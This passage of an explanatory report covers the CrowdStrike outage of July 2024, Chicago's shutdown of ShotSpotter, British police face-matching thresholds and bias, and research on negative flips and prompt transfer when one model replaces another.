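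### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

The day before the ban on new Kaspersky agreements took effect, a routine update to CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed customers' computers. The update contained two new rules for detecting the misuse of named pipes. Customers lost Falcon's protection when their computers crashed, although nobody had decided to withdraw the software.

The format for these rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This mismatch had caused no trouble since February because the last field contained a wildcard in earlier rules and in the company's tests. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows.

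CrowdStrike found several places where it could have stopped the error. It could have checked the number of fields when it built the sensor, or tested a rule that used the last field. It had built the program that inspected new rules on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. The sensor lacked a routine check against reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike released the new rules partly because four earlier sets had worked, but none of those sets had used the faulty part.

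The fault was in how the software handled a file of rules, not in a learned model. CrowdStrike describes these rules as "separate and distinct" from the AI on the sensor. The company sells that AI and had reason to protect its reputation, but its account of the coding error is detailed. Microsoft examined crash records from customers and confirmed a memory-reading error in CrowdStrike's driver. A new AI model delivered through the same process could cause the same kind of crash, however accurate it was.

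### Why recovery took people at the machines

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that came online afterwards were safe. Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed, because the file was on their disks and the driver that read it loaded early each time Windows started.

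*Microsoft changes Windows in attempt to prevent next CrowdStrike-style catastrophe* explains that many machines crashed before they could check for the corrected file and download it. The usual remote repair therefore did not work. Somebody usually had to go to the computer, start it in a recovery mode and delete the bad file. At 15 minutes per machine, 20 technicians would need more than 60 hours of continuous work to repair 5,000 computers, not counting travel.

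Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The economic effects were much larger than this share suggests because many of CrowdStrike's customers were businesses that run critical services. Microsoft published instructions and repair scripts, and sent hundreds of engineers to work with customers. CrowdStrike also helped Microsoft develop a faster repair for machines in Microsoft's cloud, where software can reach a virtual computer's disk from outside.

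CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that by the evening of 24 July, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97 percent of what it had been before the update. It reached about 99 percent on 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation. These percentages make the repair look more complete than it was, because they cover all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. For example, if the update had crashed a quarter of the machines, 3 percent still missing would mean that 12 percent of the crashed machines were still out of service. CrowdStrike did not publish the share of machines that crashed.

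### Components that a system cannot start without

Kaspersky's software also had kernel access, but it removed itself from nearly a million computers without a comparable disaster because it was still working. It could download its replacement, install it and delete its own files in the right order. A planned removal can use the outgoing product to carry out many of the steps, but a failed product cannot perform them, and if it prevents the computer from starting, nothing else on the computer can either.

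Windows can run without Falcon, but when Falcon's driver crashes during start-up, Windows crashes too. If a system cannot start without a component, that component cannot be withdrawn safely, because losing it unexpectedly also removes the means of replacing it. Similarly, if an AI system must approve every login and it goes down, the administrators who could repair it may be unable to log in.

When security software fails, the rest of the system can either continue without its checks, which engineers call failing open, or stop, which they call failing closed. Failing open keeps the service running, but it gives attackers a reason to crash the security software before they break in. Security products are designed to resist being switched off because attackers would otherwise disable them first. An operator has to decide for each role whether an outage or an unprotected period would be worse,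 and preferably test that choice by disconnecting the AI system and restarting everything else. In either case, administrators need a way to access the system that does not go through the AI.

Microsoft recommends reducing the conflict by keeping only a small sensor in the kernel to collect data and block actions. The product can read rule files and manage updates outside the kernel. With that design, the missing 21st value would probably have crashed only one replaceable program. The computer would have lost some protection for a while, but it could still have downloaded the repair.

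### Staged rollout and rollback

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike released sensor updates more cautiously than rule updates. It tested new sensor versions on its own computers, then on early adopters' computers, before offering them to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The learned models came with the sensor, so these precautions covered them too. Rule files went to all eligible machines at once, so a customer that had chosen to keep an older sensor could still receive the faulty rules within minutes.

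After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged rollout for the rules as well. An update goes first to a small group of machines, then to progressively larger groups, called rings, with a waiting period after each. CrowdStrike can roll the update back if it finds a problem, and customers can choose when and where they receive updates. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1 percent of the affected computers and stopped there, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. However, monitoring has to count a missing report as a possible crash, because a computer that crashes during start-up may never send an error report.

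Staging delays protection, a serious drawback for rules meant to answer new attacks quickly. If a malicious program is already spreading, customers in the last ring may be infected while the supplier waits for results from the first. A supplier can shorten the waits in an emergency, but that is also when people write and test rules in a hurry. Even a half-hour wait would probably have exposed the fault in July 2024, since the crashes began almost as soon as machines received the file.

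Rollback has a limit too, since it works only if the part of the system that performs it keeps running when the new version fails. CrowdStrike withdrew its update in little more than an hour, but customers still faced days of repairs because their machines could not receive the withdrawal.

### How far Windows had changed by late 2026

Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually through deployment rings and monitor the results. This directly addresses CrowdStrike's July failure and applies whether the software runs inside or outside the kernel. A more ambitious change, the Windows endpoint security platform, lets security products detect and block suspicious activity from outside the kernel.

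Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that the platform was generally available on Windows 11. Windows now handles the sensitive work in the kernel and notifies the security product of activity involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows stores its settings) and other system objects. Windows also has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up, a protection the computers lacked in July 2024.

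Adoption had barely begun by early December. Of the eight products on Microsoft's list, only Bitdefender's free antivirus and Sophos Endpoint were due before the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon, ESET's product and a preview of Microsoft's own Defender were due in the first quarter of 2027, and products from SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI by the middle of that year. These dates are the companies' plans, and a product that supports the platform may still keep its old drivers. CrowdStrike said it would use the platform to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, which suggests it does not intend to leave the kernel soon.

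A security vendor may have technical reasons to keep some of its software in the Windows kernel. Sophos has described five kernel drivers in its own product. Two of them intercept network traffic, which is not among the areas Microsoft named for the first release of its platform for running security software outside the kernel. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out that Microsoft has not imposed a general ban on kernel drivers, and that security software outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer or apply a wrong rule. Such failures should be easier to contain than failures inside the kernel.

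The same article notes that detection will depend more on one central component of Windows. Antivirus products should become easier to remove as they give up their own drivers, since less of each product will be tied into the computer's startup. But a flaw in Microsoft's component could affect many competing products at once, and customers could not avoid it by switching between them.

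## Police tools: gunshot detection in Chicago and face matching in Britain

In September 2024 Chicago switched off ShotSpotter, a system that alerts police to gunfire. That autumn, British police chiefs restricted the software that compares suspects' faces with the Police National Database, then lifted the restriction within weeks because officers were getting fewer leads. Both cases produced far more data than the Pentagon's change of models or the transfer of Kaspersky's customers. But most of the data are counts of the tools' output, such as alerts and possible matches, and police can lose many of those without losing much ability to solve crimes or help victims.

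### How ShotSpotter locates gunfire

ShotSpotter, a product of the American company SoundThinking, uses microphones on poles and rooftops to locate gunshots. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the gun was about 170 metres closer to it. The places that fit that description form a curve on a map. A third microphone adds another curve, and the shot came from near the point where the curves cross. Echoes from buildings make the estimate less exact.

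Software then classifies the sound, because fireworks and backfiring cars can resemble gunfire. A reviewer at the company listens to the recording and decides whether to send an alert, normally within about a minute of the shot. In Chicago, dispatchers sent officers to the location even if nobody had called 911.

SoundThinking and the Chicago police repeatedly said that the sensors detected more than 97 percent of gunfire. Type Investigations (2024) and a local newspaper found shootings that the sensors had apparently missed, and the company offered no explanation. That figure is hard to check because nobody has a full list of the shots that neither a sensor nor a resident reported.

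### What officers found at the scene

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counts 50,176 alerts that sent police to a location. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556. That is 9.1 percent of all alerts, the figure the Inspector General reports, or 10.9 percent of alerts with a recorded outcome.

The main objection is that an alert may be correct even when officers find nothing. Someone may fire into the air and drive off, or officers may miss a cartridge case in the dark. But not all 4,556 finds can be credited to ShotSpotter, since neighbours will have called 911 about some of the same shots.

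The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law group, reported similar results in May 2021. According to WBEZ (2024), it found that nearly 86 percent of police deployments to alerts led to no formal report of any crime. A list of studies from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) gives the total as more than 40,000 such trips in 21 months, or about 60 a day. The objection about missing evidence applies here too, but the trips took up officers' time whether or not anyone had fired a gun.

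The criminologist Eric Piza led a study of what changed in Kansas City and Chicago after the cities adopted ShotSpotter. Northeastern University, where Piza works, reports that police learned of gunfire sooner and reached the scene faster. But gun violence did not fall in either city, and police were no more likely to solve shootings. According to WBEZ (2024), the US Justice Department funded the study, which also found that officers seized more guns.

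This is the best evidence on the tool's value, because it tracks alerts through to their results and the funder had no obvious stake in the answer. It is less useful for Chicago's decision because it measured what happened when the tool was introduced. Removing the tool might not fully reverse those changes, since police and residents may have changed their habits around it in the meantime.

### Chicago after the shutdown

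Mayor Brandon Johnson had promised in his campaign to end the contract. According to FOX Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, he said that ShotSpotter cost too much and led to overpolicing in Black and brown neighbourhoods, and that there was no evidence it worked. The council passed an ordinance to keep the system, but Johnson called it unenforceable and shut the system down.

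The wave of gun violence that opponents of the shutdown had warned of did not come. In the neighbourhoods that had used ShotSpotter, homicides were more than 32 percent lower in the nine months after the shutdown than in the nine months before, and violent crime was more than 11 percent lower, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). This is good evidence against the worst forecasts but weak evidence about ShotSpotter's effect, because violent crime was falling in many American cities at the time.

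The figures come from the UChicago Justice Project, a University of Chicago research group that also studied response times. Its *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares the six months before the shutdown with the six months after it. Police reached Priority 1 calls, the most urgent kind, 4.2 minutes faster on average in the beats that had lost ShotSpotter. The project suggests that officers who were no longer responding to alerts could answer these calls sooner. But response times also improved about half as much in beats that had never had sensors, so the removal accounts for at most about two of the 4.2 minutes.

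City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* makes the stronger objection that the two six-month periods fall in different seasons. The months before September include the summer, when Chicago is most violent, and the months after it include the winter. Every beat gets quieter in winter, but those with the most summer shootings have the most room to improve, and the city had put its sensors in violent areas. The project also compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. This comparison accounts for the seasons, but not for City Journal's other complaint, that the city records response times unreliably.

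Johnson has cited the faster responses to defend the decision. Rob Vargas, the sociologist who directs the project, told The Daily Line that the study does not claim the removal directly caused the faster responses.

In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking objects that the analysis leaves out the system's main purpose, which is to detect gunfire that nobody reports. The company wants the contract back, but it is right about this, because a faster response to 911 calls does not help someone wounded in a shooting that no one called in.

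The news site CWB Chicago has tried to count those people. By August 2025, less than 11 months after the shutdown, it had listed 54 people whom police found shot when no one had called 911 or callers had given a wrong or vague location, according to WTTW News' *CPD Data Shows Steep Drop in Shootings, Homicides* (2025). Vargas rejects the list as a measure of the removal's effect. It includes no comparison with the period when ShotSpotter was running, when some victims also went unreported, and it does not establish how many of the 54 an earlier arrival would have helped. But it does cover the people the system was supposed to help.

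It also casts some doubt on the largest claim for ShotSpotter. City council member Bill Conway told FOX Chicago that the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a different research group, estimates that the system saved 85 lives a year. At the rate of CWB's list, police would find about 60 such victims a year, so even if ShotSpotter had saved every one of them, the total would fall short of 85. Unless CWB missed many cases, much of the benefit would have to come from shootings that somebody also reported, where the alert could only save time.

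Removal may also leave a city worse off than if it had never bought the system. Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) describes a 2026 study of Detroit, which still uses ShotSpotter, that found residents reported gunshots less often because of it. The study, based on city data and police records, found no measurable effect on average response times, non-fatal shootings or homicide arrests. Divya Ramjee, one of the researchers, said that data on victims' outcomes could have made the study more conclusive. If Chicago residents also called less often while the sensors were running, the city lost some of the reports it would need once they were gone. Comparing the number of calls about gunfire per shooting before and after September 2024 would show whether residents went back to calling.

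### Two years without a replacement

Chicago has not replaced ShotSpotter. Johnson promised a better system when he shut it down, and the city asked for proposals in February 2025. Nine companies bid, including SoundThinking. In June 2026 the chief procurement officer told the council not to expect a contract before February 2027, according to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement could take 8*.

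In a non-binding referendum on 3 November 2026, more than 72 percent of voters backed the return of gunshot detection. The city then widened a planned trial to include every company on its shortlist, including SoundThinking. CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand* reports that the council voted 43 to 7 on 18 November for a contract within 30 days, but that the only penalty for missing the deadline is having to explain why. Mayor Johnson replied that the city would not rush into a long contract without evidence that the technology works.

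That is a sensible condition, but the city has made it hard to meet. It does not own the data that ShotSpotter collected, so it cannot freely use six years of alerts to judge the bids. The city's stated requirements also mostly concern alerts. A new system must report the position of gunfire within 60 seconds and with 95 percent accuracy, according to WTTW News' *Steep Drop in Homicides Continued for Full Year After ShotSpotter Was Removed* (2025). A product could meet both requirements without helping police solve more shootings, as happened in Piza's study, where alerts were faster but police solved no more shootings.

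Detroit police have asked to extend the city's ShotSpotter contract for nine months, at a cost of $2 million, while the city compares three bids. The extension would avoid a gap like Chicago's, but the city would be paying for a system whose benefit is in doubt. How much Chicago's gap matters depends on whether ShotSpotter saves lives.

### How British police search for a face

The Police National Database holds records from all British police forces, including about 19 million photographs of people in custody. When officers have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera, they can search those photographs for the same face using software from the German company Cognitec. Forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software.

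The software reduces each face to a set of measurements and scores every stored photograph for similarity to the suspect's. It returns only the highest-scoring photographs that are above a match threshold. If the best score for a burglar's picture is 0.83, the officer sees a possible match at a threshold of 0.80 but nothing at 0.85. A trained user must compare the faces by eye, and an investigator must then look for other evidence before acting.

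The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to find out how often the software errs. The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from a 2022 test of another company's software, and ran thousands of searches against about 180,000 images. In some searches the volunteer was among those images, and in others not. The results in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) work out as follows for every 1,000 searches of each kind:

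| Match threshold | Right person returned, when present | Wrong person returned, when the right one is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds about 7 more of every 100 people who could be found. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds less than one more per 100 and raises the rate of false results twelvefold.

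The rate of false results varied by race, sex and age. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for white women. The rate was 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people, and it was higher for people under 42 than for older people. The harm falls mainly on people whose custody photographs are in the database, because they may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with.

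At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false matches for any group, but it found 98 percent of the Asian volunteers, 91 percent of the white ones and 87 percent of the Black ones. A high threshold therefore protects innocent people from false matches but misses some real ones, and it misses more in some groups than in others.

The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well lit, but pictures from shop cameras often are not. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, so strangers have many more chances to score highly. At the same threshold, real searches probably miss more suspects and return more wrong people.

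### The threshold goes up and comes down

The Home Office received the laboratory's draft findings in March 2024, according to a parliamentary answer by the policing minister (Jones, 2026, *Police*). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which sets the threshold for all forces, then raised it enough to greatly reduce the bias.

Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little. According to council documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 percent to 14 percent. The council lowered the threshold again, which Wilding and Boffey date to the month after the increase. The police inspectorate's later account, summarised in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective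 facial recognition helps*, says the council announced the increase and reversed it within November 2024. By both accounts, forces had only a few weeks to adapt.

The public heard about the bias in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of it only the week before, which it called disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

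The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. The Home Office's summary gives the software a success rate of over 99 percent at the operational setting. Results from the laboratory's test suggest that this setting is a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, the range in which the differences between groups were large.

### What a fall from 56 to 14 percent means

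In Chicago, the two sides disagree about whether ShotSpotter ever provided the capability its supporters claim. In Britain, nobody disputes that leads fell, and the fall was enough to bring the biased setting back. But the council's figures do not separate right leads from wrong ones, so they do not show how often police identified the right person, which is the outcome that matters.

The difference can be very large. The example below uses 1,000 searches, of which 560 produced a possible match at the lower threshold and 140 at the higher one, and assumes that all 140 were correct. The number of correct leads the forces lost then depends on how well the software handles the pictures. The first column uses success rates close to those in the laboratory's test at 0.80 and 0.90, and the second uses invented rates for poor pictures.

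| Per 1,000 searches | Clear pictures | Poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at the lower threshold | 99% | 90% |
| Success rate at the higher threshold | 92% | 40% |
| Correct leads at the lower threshold | 151 | 315 |
| Correct leads at the higher threshold | 140 | 140 |
| Correct leads lost | 11 (7%) | 175 (56%) |
| False leads avoided | 409 | 245 |

Forces lost 75 percent of their leads in both columns. If the pictures were clear, they lost almost nothing of value and avoided 409 fruitless comparisons. If the pictures were poor, they lost more than half of the suspects they would have found and had serious grounds for complaint. In both cases, the result of the lost-capability measure described earlier depends on whether performance means leads or correct leads.

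The inspectorate reports that the higher threshold reduced successful matches as well as false ones, so some capability was lost, but no published figure shows how much. Forces could have measured the loss by following up a few hundred searches that produced a lead only at the lower threshold, but most were not equipped to do this. In November 2026, inspectors reported that forces generally could not show that face searches had improved their performance, even though they were making more than 300,000 a year.

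The reported match rate depends heavily on what a force counts as a match. About 98 percent of Police Scotland's searches in 2023–24 produced no potential match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. At that time, before the threshold changed, the national figure for searches with a possible match was supposedly 56 percent. The likeliest explanation is that the Scottish figure includes only matches that passed a human check. If so, most of the software's results were of no use to Scottish officers.

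False leads also cause harm that a count of leads does not measure. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton after face-matching software linked him to a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited. Officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest, but this did not prevent it. The force later wrote to him that his arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Inspectors could not establish whether the bias had caused other wrongful arrests, but they found that investigators sometimes acted on a match without looking for other evidence.

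People also remain a substantial fallback for the software, at least in London. The Metropolitan Police identified 10,431 of the 17,760 unknown people in the images it received in the year to March 2025, and facial recognition accounted for 2,126, or 20 percent, of those identifications. Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the force's unit of officers with exceptional memories for faces, obtained the figures and told the New Statesman that the force should spend more on staff. He is obviously attached to the unit, but judging by the figures, losing the software would reduce the force's identifications by at most a fifth, and by less if officers could make some of them by eye.

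That fallback may shrink. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from the inspectorate HMICFRS, praises the software because officers get results in seconds and no longer need to compare images manually. It also says that the software has reduced routine appeals to the public for help with identifying people. These changes save effort, but they also leave police with less practice in the methods they would need without the software.

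### The replacement algorithm

Britain's solution to the dilemma is to replace the software. The national database uses a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has since updated several times (Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). Some of the bias may therefore have remained because nobody installed a newer version.

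The Home Office instead held an open competition, judging bidders partly on their algorithms' accuracy, and chose the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory also tested Idemia's algorithm. According to Biometric Update, the algorithm found every person who was present and returned no false matches across a range of thresholds, for all demographic groups. On the test pictures, police would no longer have to accept more missed suspects to get fewer false matches. Pictures from real cases will be harder to match, and the Home Office planned an operational trial for early 2026 to see how well the algorithm works on them.

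The replacement has taken longer than the Home Office first suggested. In December 2025 it expected the new algorithm to be in operation in 2026. In November 2026 it said it would make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The inspectorate wants the new national system running by December 2027, almost four years after the Home Office saw the draft findings. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that police are still using the old algorithm at biased settings.

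Replacing the algorithm leaves open who chooses the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the new software "can be used" at settings that show no significant differences between groups, and leaves later changes to the police. A UK parliamentary committee has asked ministers whether forces will have to stay within those settings. If the new software returns fewer leads because it makes fewer mistakes, forces may well repeat their 2024 complaint. The inspectorate has asked police chiefs to set rules by the end of 2027 for recording the outcomes of face searches, because without such records nobody will be able to tell whether the complaint is justified.

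## Experiments on replacing one model with another

The Home Office, like most buyers of a substitute, judged bidders partly on accuracy when it chose new face-matching software. An accuracy score does not show whether the new system makes the same mistakes as the old one. Lauren Kahn warns that operators keep checking for the old model's mistakes, and this can happen even when the substitute makes fewer mistakes.

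### A more accurate assistant that hurt its users

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, ran an experiment as a web game. They hired online workers to decide whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each object. Workers who accepted the recommendation gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead use a slow but perfectly accurate check, which earned nothing.

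Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who always accepted would break even on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To earn money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares, and use the check only there. A worker who learned this perfectly would earn 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object.

Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 percent of the time. For some workers, the new version made no new mistakes. If the old Marvin failed on all blue squares, for example, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have with the old Marvin. For others, the new version failed on objects that the old one had got right, and they did worse than they would have with no update.

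This result follows from the payoffs. For a worker who always knows where Marvin fails, the extra accuracy is worth only 0.2 cents per object. But in the worst case, all the new mistakes fall among objects on which the worker has learned to trust Marvin. Out of 100 objects, a worker who keeps the old habits accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 260 − 240 = 20 cents, or 0.2 cents per object instead of 3.2.

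Workers recovered as they learned the new pattern, but the game showed them the result after every object. A missed attack raises no alert, so security analysts seldom get such feedback and would probably take longer to adjust. However, workers in the game could not judge an object themselves, while an experienced analyst may notice that an answer looks wrong.

### Counting new mistakes

Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained pairs of simple classifiers, one on 200 examples and the other on 5,000, to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The extra data improved the predictions every time, but compatibility was only 40 to 76 percent.

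A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. The paper compares two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. Both were right on 78.3 percent of images, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would create new mistakes on 5.2 percent of images without changing overall accuracy.

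Suppose that an old intrusion detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks. The new one catches 870 of those 900, and 70 of the 100 that the old one missed:

| | New detector catches | New detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector caught | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old detector missed | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 870/900, or about 96.7 percent, and the negative flip rate is 30/1,000, or 3 percent. The new detector is clearly better on average.

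Now suppose that the 30 newly missed attacks all use stolen passwords. The old detector always caught that kind, so the staff stopped checking for it and concentrated on the kinds it missed. They caught 80 of the 100 attacks it missed by hand, so detector and staff together stopped 980 attacks. If the staff keep the same habits with the new detector, they catch 24 of the 30 attacks that both detectors miss, but none of the 30 that use stolen passwords. The total stopped falls to 940 + 24 = 964, and successful attacks rise from 20 to 36.

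More generally, if the staff catch a share h of the attacks they look for, the old arrangement misses 100(1 − h) attacks and the new one misses 30(1 − h) + 30. The new arrangement is worse when

30 > 70(1 − h), or h > 57%.

So the change harms the teams that knew the old detector's weaknesses best. If somebody tells the staff about the stolen passwords, and they still know how to check for them, they might also catch 24 of those 30. The total would then be 988, better than before the change.

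### Flips in real updates

Updated malware detectors can also miss malware that they caught before. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated several detectors repeatedly, each time with three months of new apps. With some methods, detectors missed 3 to 6 percent of malware samples that they had detected before an update, even where average performance held up.

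Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of small open-weight language models such as Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They report flips as a share of the old model's correct answers rather than of all cases. Calculated this way, the rate in the example above would be 3.3 percent. On a test of difficult multiple-choice questions, the new model in each of five updates got wrong between 25 and 29 percent of the questions the old model had answered correctly, although four of the updates raised the average score. The old models got fewer than half of these questions right, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On school mathematics, where the models were much stronger, the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 lost only 2.6 percent of the correct answers.

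*MUSCLE* (2024), an earlier study of language-model updates, found more negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong) when the two models were closer in performance. An operator who replaces a banned model with one that has the same score should therefore expect the new model to make different mistakes.

### Reducing flips and what it costs

Yan and colleagues trained the new model to agree with the old one, especially where the old one was right. They minimised

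ordinary error + (α + β × c) × difference from the old model,

where c is 1 if the old model was right on that example and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, disagreeing with a correct old answer costs six times as much as disagreeing with a wrong one. Their results on photographs show that the price varies a good deal:

| Change of image classifier | Negative flip rate | Error rate of the new model |
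|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 6.4% → 2.4% | 30.3% → 30.5% |
| Larger design | 4.9% → 2.9% | 25.9% → 26.5% |
| Larger design and more training data | 3.6% → 2.4% | 23.8% → 27.9% |

In the last row, the method gave up about four points of accuracy to avoid one point of flips.

Ghiani and colleagues applied the same idea to malware, with mixed results. For one update method on one collection of apps, it cut flips from 3.4 to 1.2 percent of malware and lowered detection by less than a percentage point. On another collection, it cut flips from 2.9 to 1.8 percent, but detection fell from 85 to 81 percent. A defender would probably not accept that drop in detection in return for fewer flips, though the figures varied considerably.

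Retraining on all the old and new data did better on both counts in the second collection, with 0.5 percent flips and 92 percent detection. Antivirus companies can hardly do this, because hundreds of thousands of new malicious programs appear every day. An agency with a smaller detector might manage it if it has kept its data, but Chicago could not, because it does not own its ShotSpotter records.

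Another method averages the answers of a group of models, called an ensemble, so that one model's peculiar mistakes matter less. Yan and colleagues used 16 image classifiers in both the old and new systems, which reduced the flip rate to 1.7 percent and improved accuracy. Each ensemble needed more computing because it had 187 million parameters, compared with 12 million for a single model. The old system also has to be an ensemble, so the operator must choose this method long before needing a replacement.

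For language models, *MUSCLE* adds a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to preserve the old model's correct answers. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter reduced negative flips from 10.3 to 6.1 percent and mostly kept the new model's gains. All these methods require access to the model's parameters or its training. A customer of a closed commercial model usually has neither and can change little except the prompt.

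### Moving prompts to another model

Anyone who rebuilds a workflow for a new model, as the Pentagon had to do in Maven, needs to know how well the old prompts still work. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming problems, giving prompts written for OpenAI's GPT-4o unchanged to two newer OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and to the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B. All four models are now well behind the best.

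They also built an automatic translator. It first tunes prompts for the old and new models on practice tasks, by proposing revisions and testing which ones score better. GPT-5 then compares the paired prompts, describes how they differ, and applies that description to prompts for other tasks. The operator therefore does not have to tune every prompt again. Averaged over five sets of problems, the shares solved were:

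| New model | GPT-4o's prompt unchanged | Prompt after translation |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 42.6% |

With prompts tuned for it, o3 averaged 69.8 percent, about 6 points higher than with the old prompts. Translating the prompts recovered nearly nine-tenths of that difference. But GPT-4o had averaged only 45 percent, so o3 was far ahead even with the old prompts. A user who switched to o3 and kept the old prompts would therefore have missed part of the potential improvement, but would not have lost performance they already had.

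A fallback is often weaker than the model it replaces, and switching to it then loses capability. The overall averages don't show this for Llama, because on one set of problems GPT-4o solved only 5 percent, which is oddly low, while Llama solved 20 percent. Without that set, GPT-4o averaged 55 percent, while Llama averaged 41 percent with the old prompts and 47 percent with translated ones. Translating the prompts recovered less than half of the drop, and better wording probably cannot recover much of the rest.

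Switching models can lower performance less in a workflow with several agents. Wang and colleagues used four agents to find similar examples, plan, write code and correct it. On one set of problems, this workflow solved 92.7 percent with GPT-4o and 87.6 percent after all four agents switched to Llama. With a single prompt, the same switch had lowered the score on these problems by 22 points. The correcting agent may have repaired some of the weaker model's mistakes, and changing the model behind that agent alone lowered the score by more than 4 points.

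Translation hardly helped the workflow. It raised the all-Llama result by 0.2 points, and when only the planning agent had changed models, it lowered the score from 92.1 to 87.2 percent. It seemed more useful on harder agent tasks. For o3, it raised the share of repairs completed in real software projects by a relative 27 percent over the unchanged prompt, which would turn a success rate of 30 percent into 38, for example. The team, some of whom work at the consulting company Accenture, was testing its own method.

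Studies from 2026 mostly find smaller average effects. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that advice drawn from a model's own work improved its results by 3.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for advice from another model. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model raised another's score on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings and lowered it in 16.

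Accuracy can change little on average even when many individual answers change. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), giving a model a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference between sentences by only 1.4 percent on average, but changed about one answer in ten. A new prompt can therefore change answers even when the model stays the same.

Some prompts do not transfer at all. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut the examples in prompts to the minimum that each model needed, and one prompt shortened for a Qwen model failed on all five other models. Instructions about meaning seem to transfer best. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, which tested 128,000 labelled cases, found that these transferred reliably, while rules about output format and suppliers' own conventions needed rewriting. This fits Verint's experience,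 where the old prompt carried over well but two candidate models could not produce the required format. The paper also found that automatic translation matched expert-written prompts with 97 percent less manual revision.

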